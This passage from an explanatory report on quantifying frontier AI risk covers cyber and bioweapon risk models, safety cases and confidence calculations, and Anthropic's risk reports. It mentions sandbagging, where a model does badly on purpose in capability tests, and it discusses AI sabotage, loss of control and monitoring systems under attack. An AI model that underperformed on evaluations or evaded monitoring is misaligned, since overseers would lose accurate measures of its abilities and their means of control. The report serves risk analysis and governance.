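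Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI changes each number, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. They then asked experts what would happen if criminals had an AI model that could solve a given task and every easier one, such as how likely the criminals would be to get into a small firm's network.

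An expert has to estimate the probability of harm from a benchmark score, because no formula converts one into the other. Sometimes the link between them is weak. For example, the team used Cybench to predict how ransom negotiations would go because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but admitted that neither benchmark suited this step.

### Experts and language models as estimators

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, then discussed them with the others and revised them. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

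For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

The team compared the two methods on the scenario that the human experts had covered. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the risk model multiplies these numbers, the differences compound, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues think the language model may have underestimated the risk throughout.

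The language model also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI model than from a weaker one, even though the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made mistakes too. One estimated a quantity at a third of its level without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that level.

### How much damage AI adds

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that criminals with the best AI of late 2025 would do more damage than criminals without AI. Estimated damage rose the most for invoice fraud. It fell for espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the language model used to make the estimates predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The model also gave narrower ranges than the estimates for criminals without AI. If the original range has a long upper tail, cutting it off lowers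 the average, so some of the decrease may come from the method.

For ransomware against small firms, a simulation based on the language model's estimates gave these figures for annual damage:

| AI that criminals can use | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Models that can solve all the benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

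The most likely value nearly doubles from the first row to the second, but the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom in the first row and almost 100 times in the second. If a regulator set the limit on damage anywhere between $30 million and $1.7 billion, it couldn't tell with confidence from the model whether either generation of AI complied. The first row also can't be compared with the $102 million for criminals without AI, because that figure came from multiplying best guesses rather than from a simulation.

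The range doesn't include every source of error. The team assumed that criminals can use the AI model's full abilities, without any safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their security in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the risk models can already help people decide which dangers to deal with first.

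### Asking for the answer directly

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that the multiplication helps, because people find it hard to estimate the chance that a given attacker completes a given step, and because the number of attacks could rise sharply once a method becomes profitable. The commenter thought cybersecurity experts would do better if somebody described the AI model to them in detail and asked how much damage it would cause in a year, but still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning so that others could check it.

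Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Both worms relied on unusually powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked. Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such tools within three months.

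The risk model's estimate of the extra damage from the first major worm was about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters from the same study, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round, the typical respondent expected total damage from worms to rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. These direct estimates were higher than the model's, but they covered all worms, not only the first major one.

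The two methods roughly agree on the scale of the danger, but the respondents had read an earlier version of the report, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating all the figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

Such estimates can also go out of date quickly. In the survey, the median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at building such tools than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative and can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would already meet their condition.

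### From a laboratory test to an epidemic

For biological weapons, the evidence includes a few past attacks and some laboratory studies. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He asked how much this chance would rise if AI passed two tests:

- With AI, the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points.
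- AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of specialists considers satisfactory.

His model has six inputs. He estimates how many people have different levels of training, what share of them could make the virus, and how the practical obstacles to an attack would affect their chances. He then estimates how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He based the estimates on past attacks, similar events in other fields, a survey of forecasters and interviews with biologists. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures.

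| Estimate for one year | Without this AI (90% range) | With this AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In Righetti's model, AI increases the number of people who could engineer a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the additional people have less training and, he thinks, are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. His figure for those biologists, 0.3 attempts per million people a year, is a judgement, because nobody can measure such a rate.

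Righetti estimates that AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk, or about one in 120. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. If that limit is annual, AI that passed both tests would exceed it by a factor of 850, or 500 by the reviewers' figures. Without safeguards, such AI would still exceed the limit even if the estimate were a hundred times too high. A rough risk model can therefore show that a developer is breaking a strict limit, but not that the developer is complying with one.

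Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed a larger group for the Forecasting Research Institute, made up of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the respondents considered thirteen scenarios for AI's abilities, and that the top generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

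The survey's fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but he worked on the survey, so the two results aren't fully independent. The survey also covers more than lone attackers, which may explain its higher baseline.

### Checking one step by experiment

Researchers can test some of the steps in risk models. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly chose some of the novices to use language models as well as the internet, and removed the biological safeguards from some of those language models.

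Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the novices with only the internet would complete all three tasks, and 27 per cent of those with language models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people against four, so chance easily explains the difference. Virologists did worst, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters did best, predicting 8 and 16 per cent.

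The respondents had overestimated the success rate with language models by a factor of five. When they learned this, their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 30 left their estimate unchanged and nine raised it.

This may not be a mistake, because the question included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices' skills. Respondents also said that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they would only about double their estimate of the risk. Still, a good experiment can settle one number in a risk model and barely change the total. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200, and Parry and colleagues found that this range narrowed notably in the second survey. The forecasters may have agreed more because they had seen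 one another's answers as well as the results.

The experiment used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The respondents expected only slow improvement. They thought that 11 per cent of novices with language models would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2030.

### Bands for loss of control

Losing control of an AI system has not yet caused a catastrophe, and no trial can safely create one. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment has adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the Reactor Safety Study, for such dangers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls for assessors to cover the whole range of possible harms to society, because most assessments look only at a few well-known ones.

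The assessors begin with a list of the AI system's features, including what it can do, what it knows and which tools it can use. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, then work backwards from each harm to find paths they missed. For each path they choose a severity level and a likelihood level and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which decision-makers can use alongside other evidence.

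*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a matrix with ten levels, in which severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic and the bands cover whole orders of magnitude. An assessor might put the probability of an event between one in 1,000 and one in 100, but wouldn't give a single figure such as 0.4 per cent.

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because a precise probability would suggest evidence that doesn't exist. An AI model, unlike a power grid, has no components with known failure rates. It may also fail in new ways that nobody had listed, and they compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

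One suggested way to estimate likelihood is to multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. For loss of control, the second factor would have to be the chance that the AI system itself uses the ability against its developer's wishes. Suppose assessors put the first factor between 10 and 100 per cent, and the other two between 1 and 10 per cent each. The risk then ranges from one in 100,000, if all three are at their lowest, to one in 100, if all three are at their highest. Tenfold uncertainty in each factor becomes 1,000-fold uncertainty in the result.

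Even this shows that the AI system in the example exceeds Russell's limit of one in 100 million, but not whether it would meet a limit of one in 1,000.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

A developer might try to satisfy Russell with a much more detailed calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue, as Bostrom does, that an estimate must include the chance that it is wrong, and that this chance matters more than the result when the calculated risk is very small:

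P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

If the calculated yearly risk is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a serious mistake is one in 1,000 and the risk after a mistake is 10⁻³, the total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times what the developer claimed and a hundred times Russell's limit. If the developer improves the calculation until it gives 10⁻¹², the total is still about 10⁻⁶. To get below the limit with the original figure, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a serious mistake to about one in 110,000.

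A second, equally reliable argument for safety would reduce the risk to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, below Russell's limit, but only if its flaws were independent of those of the first. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that both arguments contained the same mistake, the risk would be about 10⁻⁷, ten times the limit.

The weak point of the argument is that someone has to guess how high the risk would be if the calculation were wrong. A person who guesses 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³ gets a total of only 2 × 10⁻⁹. For human extinction, 10⁻³ is a little higher than most AI experts would say, since the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave about one in 2,600 a year. A regulator therefore can't use the argument to find the true risk, but it does show that the claimed 10⁻⁹ is very weak evidence of what that risk is.

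Larger estimates are much less vulnerable to mistakes in the calculation. If the calculated chance of an epidemic is 1 per cent a year, a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously wrong can add at most 0.1 percentage points.

### What specialists think is missing

Jackson and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these problems. One conclusion was that analysts can only model some of the ways in which AI might cause harm, so the sum of their scenarios is probably lower than the total risk. That sum is useful for comparing safeguards, but a developer can't use it to prove that its risk is below a limit, because that requires an upper bound.

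Analysts also can't check their models against the catastrophes the models describe, because those haven't happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ so much about the damage that checking is difficult, and SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents. Checking may become harder as criminals adopt AI, because there will be fewer attacks without it to use as a baseline.

The participants suggested some partial checks. Analysts can vary each input and see whether the result changes much. They can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes these checks is less sensitive to bad inputs, but it can still be wrong.

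Many participants wanted better evidence for the risk models. Benchmarks mainly show whether an AI model has an ability, but participants wanted tests designed for particular steps in a scenario. They also pointed out that cybersecurity has a common list of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, which SaferAI used. No similar list exists for biological weapons or loss of control, so two teams that model the same danger may divide it into different steps and get results that nobody can compare.

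Workshop participants disagreed about using language models as experts. Human experts who understand both AI and the danger in question are scarce and expensive. But Jackson and colleagues think it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems. The systems' answers may be biased, and more capable systems may infer what the answers will be used for.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models of the same danger, as in climate science. If models with different assumptions give similar results, people can trust them more. If the results differ, the differences show which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues add that it may be enough for the models to agree on which safeguard works best, even if their estimates of the damage are far apart. That is true for a company choosing between safeguards, but a regulator applying a compliance test has to use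 the estimate itself.

### The margin each estimate would need

A regulator could allow for uncertainty by requiring the top of the range to be below the limit. The last column shows how far below the limit the best estimate would then have to be.

| Harm in one year | Best estimate | Top of 90% range | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against small firms, AI of late 2025 | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 17 times |
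| Epidemic started by a lone attacker, Righetti | 1.0% | 13% | 13 times |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker, reviewers | 0.6% | 3.3% | 6 times |

For these harms, risk models can now probably provide an estimate within a factor of about ten or twenty. Even that may be optimistic, because it relies on the estimators to judge their own uncertainty, and the virologists in the laboratory study confidently predicted eight times as many successes with language models as there were. The ransomware estimate also covers only one kind of attack. A limit on all cybercrime would need many more models, and their errors might not cancel out.

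Analysts are most likely to improve the cyber estimates, because criminals attack firms every day and analysts can use each year's damage to correct their forecasts. For biological attacks, they can run more trials of single steps, but they will still have to guess how many people would attempt an attack.

Neither kind of check is available for loss of control. In the example with three bands, the middle of the range is about one in 3,000 and the top is 30 times higher. Assessors who are careful and honest about their assumptions may be able to defend a choice between one in 100 and one in 10,000. If a developer claimed a risk below one in a million, regulators would mostly be judging whether they trust its calculation.

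## What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer's risk estimate could ask for a safety case. The developer would then have to write down every claim it relies on and its reasons for believing each, which makes mistakes easier to find. But a safety case contains a probability of disaster only if somebody has estimated one by other means.

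### Claims, evidence and doubts

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Railways, airlines and offshore oil companies now use them too. The operator starts a safety case when development begins and keeps it up to date until the system goes out of service.

The developer begins with a top claim, such as that a model is safe to release, and breaks it into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. At every step, the developer gives an argument for why the sub-claims establish the claim above them. The argument usually depends on a further condition, called a side-claim. If the developer splits the risk by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

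### A safety case for a model that can't hack

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious cyber harm. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports it in four steps:

1. **Divide the attacks.** Some attacks are of known kinds, and others are new kinds that AI makes possible. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.
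2. **List the easiest known attacks.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.
3. **Replace the claim with one that a test can check.** The developer now claims that the model scores below apprentice level on two sets of hacking puzzles, one about finding flaws and the other about exploiting them.
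4. **Present the results.** The developer also has to show that the testers got the best out of the model. They may have given it poor tools, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Goemans and colleagues name defeaters for each part. Testers may pick puzzles that the model is bad at, because the company wants to release it. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list in step 2 may omit them. A new kind of attack could do damage before anyone notices, and a company that discovers one has a strong commercial reason to leave the model online. Outside reviewers and cautious pass marks would help with some of these problems, but the template includes several side-claims without support, such as the assumption that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test would underestimate a model.

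This kind of argument suited the models of 2024 better than it suits current ones. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber tasks. A developer whose model can do serious harm has to argue either that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it, and puzzle scores do little to support either argument.

### Two different probabilities

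In their safety case template, Goemans and colleagues used the word "unacceptable" in the top claim instead of a numerical risk limit. They thought nobody could reliably check a model against such a limit, and that linking puzzle scores to it would make the assessment look more rigorous than it was. They admit that the template treats every claim as true once evidence supports it, and suggest attaching a probability to each claim.

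Confidence in a safety case would be a different probability from the one in a risk limit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sunshine tomorrow, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, so we can be 95 per cent confident in the forecast. That confidence level would still make sense if the forecast were "a 70 per cent chance of sun". Similarly, a developer could claim that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is below 1 per cent, and be 95 per cent confident in the argument for that claim.

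A compliance test depends on both probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them with the same sum that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use for flawed calculations. Suppose a developer claims a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million and is 95 per cent confident in its safety case. If the risk would be one in 100 should the case be wrong, the total is

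0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or one in 2,000, which is 50,000 times what the developer claimed.

Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make either a very strong claim that is hard to defend or a weaker, numerical claim that is easier to defend. In other industries, a developer can also point to a standard such as aviation's DO-178. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so companies decide for themselves when they have done enough.

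### How confidence falls

Barrett and colleagues used invented figures to try to calculate confidence in a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three sub-claims, each with its own evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is trustworthy.

| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
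|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh figure, 0.8, is for the side-claim that connects the three sub-claims to the main claim. If all seven parts are necessary and independent, confidence in the main claim is

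0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Each part has a confidence of at least 60 per cent, but if the parts are independent, the whole has only 17 per cent. A more cautious method doesn't assume independence and adds up the doubts about each part. Here they total 1.5, which is more than 1, so the method can't guarantee any confidence in the whole.

To be 95 per cent confident in this fragment, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven parts, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard for claims about future events. A full safety case has many more parts. With 50 necessary parts at 99.3 per cent each, confidence in the top claim would be about 70 per cent.

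A developer who states a claim that others left unstated also ends up with a lower calculated confidence, even though the argument has improved. If a regulator set a minimum for confidence calculated this way, companies would have a reason to submit short, vague safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues found the exercise more useful for deciding what to check next. In their example, settling a doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence in the whole fragment from 17 to 25 per cent, while settling a doubt about taking the model offline would raise it only to 20 per cent. So if both doubts take the same effort to investigate, the developer should look into detection first.

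### Six answers from three numbers

Barrett and colleagues took both methods from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed an approach to safety cases called Assurance 2.0. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use. They now choose the formula according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. The table shows how much the choice of formula matters for three sub-claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

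| How the three sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are connected | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later two, given the earlier ones | 76% |
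| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| They all remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| They are independent reasons to believe the same thing | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3 to 45 per cent, a factor of 150, depending on how the assessor thinks the claims are related.

The new formulas don't help with Barrett's example. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that its three sub-claims build on one another, since the developer can't react to an attack it hasn't detected. The confidences already reflect this dependence, so multiplying them gives the right answer.

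A developer would do best to give independent reasons for the same claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, tests give 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. But someone has to establish that independence, and if the assessor is only 90 per cent confident of it, confidence in the claim falls to about 90 per cent, which is lower than for the tests alone.

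Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA had earlier examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give absurd results. In one method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. Averaging has a similar problem. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but if the developer splits the stronger one into ten pieces at 95 per cent each, the average rises to 91 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that example contrived because smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence, but a company that wants to release a model might still split its claims this way.

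### Judging the argument first

Bloomfield and Rushby avoid most of these absurd results by calculating confidence last. Assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters, and calculate confidence only if the case passes both stages. A case with an incomplete list of hazards would fail the first stage, before any averaging could hide the omission.

For a safety case to pass, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the developer to have answered all credible doubts so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Minor doubts may stay if the developer lists them and shows that they are harmless even in combination. For instance, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not 100. This approach uses numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide how much effort a less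 dangerous component deserves.

Another option is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), by Simon Diemert and colleagues, describes a notation in which 7|8 means that the developer has resolved seven of the eight doubts raised. This doesn't overstate what the assessor knows, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A developer can also improve its score by raising easy doubts and resolving them.

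A sound argument can make test results much more informative. If we know nothing else about a system, 1,000 hours without a failure give only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. But if the design and the way engineers built it justify 95 per cent confidence that the system has no critical faults, that chance rises to at least 96 per cent, however often any remaining faults cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is how aviation regulators can reasonably certify aircraft without a billion hours of testing.

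However, they say that such confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They were writing about conventional computer systems, and nobody understands a frontier AI model that well. Assessors who applied the same standard to a frontier model would probably have to stop at the first stage. A regulator could relax the standard for AI, but the developer would then lose the prior confidence that makes limited testing sufficient.

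### Why it doesn't replace a risk model

Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case for AI as equivalent to a risk model, although it can look like one because it describes attackers, methods and targets. Risk modelers try to find every important path to a harm and estimate how likely it is. People writing a safety case look for the smallest set of evidence that credibly shows the system is safe, and can succeed without exploring many of the paths.

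The difference grows when a testable claim replaces an untestable one, as in step 3 of the cyber template. Low scores on hacking puzzles may be good evidence that a model can't help an amateur attack a power station, but they don't show how such an attack would happen or what would stop it.

Touzet and colleagues want developers to use risk models as evidence inside safety cases. If the top claim is that the yearly risk is below one in 10,000, the risk model must supply the estimate, and the rest of the case gives reasons to believe the model, such as why the experts' estimates are credible and why the list of scenarios is complete enough. But the case can't make the estimate more precise than the risk model allows.

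Barrett and colleagues found that even this can fail for unforeseen attacks. The cyber template deals with these by monitoring for them. If assessors doubt that the monitoring is fast enough, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the risk from that doubt, and they can't do so for an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

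### The Nimrod inquiry

Touzet and colleagues also cite Leveson's objection that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe most likely caused the fire.

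The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed for the Ministry of Defence about a year and a half before the accident. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but the Ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, still signed off the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

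His inquiry shows that a full set of documents and an independent adviser don't guarantee that anybody has looked for the danger. Wasil and colleagues' warning against treating years without a catastrophe as proof of safety applies here too. The inquiry examined a single bad safety case after a crash, so it doesn't show that safety cases usually fail.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft, instead of long documents by outside consultants. Leveson wants authors to try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI companies bring in outsiders to find flaws in the safety case.

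These remedies partly conflict for AI. A complete argument about a general-purpose model would be very long, and the people who know the model best work for the company that wants to sell it. Companies' current policies do little to offset that commercial interest. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies' safety frameworks a zero on involving internal auditors.

### Anthropic's risk reports

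Google DeepMind's safety framework proposes using safety cases, and Anthropic has published several documents that resemble them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's first full *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February. Its section on sabotage makes numbered claims, like a safety case. The first covers what to expect from a model before testing it, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. The second covers what alignment tests of the model found.

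In August 2026 Anthropic published a second, 186-page report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's report also covered a more powerful internal model that the company didn't plan to release, so most outsiders can't check what it says about that model.

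Anthropic gave the same rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1. It also rated the risk from automated AI research "low", because the model was still much less capable than the company's researchers and engineers and sped up their work only in line with current trends.

### What "low" leaves open

"Low" means that Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from the model's misbehaviour to be unlikely, but it doesn't specify how unlikely, over what period, or how confident Anthropic is. If it means one in 1,000 a year, the risk is 100 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest for AI escaping human control, assuming that their limit is annual. If it means one in a million a year, the risk is a tenth of their limit but still 100 times Russell's limit for extinction. A regulator would have to ask Anthropic what "low" means before applying either limit.

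People can also understand the same phrase differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military planners had given it a "fair chance" of success, and officials' different interpretations of those words contributed to its failure.

Anthropic's ratings also combine its estimate of the risk with its confidence in its argument, which Barrett and colleagues keep separate. Anthropic cited its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents to explain why it now called the risk "low rather than very low". Lower confidence in the argument is a good reason to raise the rating, but a reader can't tell how much of the change reflects that and how much reflects a higher estimate of the risk.

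A reader can also mistake a correction for a change of view. Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "low" in a summary, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company raised its rating to "low" in the August report. Someone who compared only the ratings couldn't tell that the first change fixed a mistake while the second reflected a new judgement.

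### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic published its trial report together with an internal review and an independent one by the evaluation group METR. The public version omits passages that might reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) let METR read these passages and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Other readers have to trust METR's judgement about the missing text. For Fable 5.1, METR tested the risk that AI speeds up AI research, and according to Anthropic, METR's findings were consistent with a "low" rating.

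Detailed documents at least allow specific corrections. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. In a safety case, evidence about one component supports a much narrower claim than evidence about the whole system.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it was published. He thought a gap of a month would have been fine a year earlier but was now a long time. A safety case is meant to stay current for as long as the system is in use, so a company that reports every six months also needs to update its report whenever it trains a more capable model.

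*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic sounded less sure of its "low" rating for automated AI research. Its best tests had become too easy to distinguish between the newest models. The commentary also describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any safety case from those months that relied on the filters would have contained a false claim, and checking its logic would not have revealed the error.

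## What the rule would require of developers

The compliance test that Touzet and colleagues sketch leaves open who should set standards for the risk models and whether the results should be public. Combined with other proposals, it gives a procedure of nine steps:

1. The regulator lists the harms that count. Koessler and colleagues would include a harm only if it would not have happened without the model, which lawyers call the but-for test. They think a limit is most justified where a single event could do great damage and no company that built a product on the model could answer for it instead.
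2. The regulator gives each developer a share of the industry's limit. The share has to cover all of the developer's models together, or a company could multiply its allowance by releasing more of them.
3. The developer builds a risk model for each listed harm. Some of the specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted outside evaluators to challenge or extend these models with their own information.
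4. The developer gathers evidence from tests, experiments and expert estimates. It also keeps a register of its assumptions, so that reviewers can see when new information overturns one.
5. The developer submits a safety case, with the risk estimate as part of the evidence.
6. Independent reviewers check it. They must not include anyone who helped the developer to prepare it.
7. After approval, the developer monitors how people use the model.
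8. The developer reports incidents and near misses.
9. The developer reassesses the risk when something important changes. The workshop's participants preferred specific triggers to a fixed timetable. Their examples included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and an assumption that turns out to be false.

Developers already take some of these steps. They test for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports. But the numerical steps are missing, as none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability or documents how it chose that tolerance. xAI comes closest, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. However, it doesn't specify what probability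 of such an event it would accept, and it has no comparable threshold for loss of control.

### Incidents and near misses

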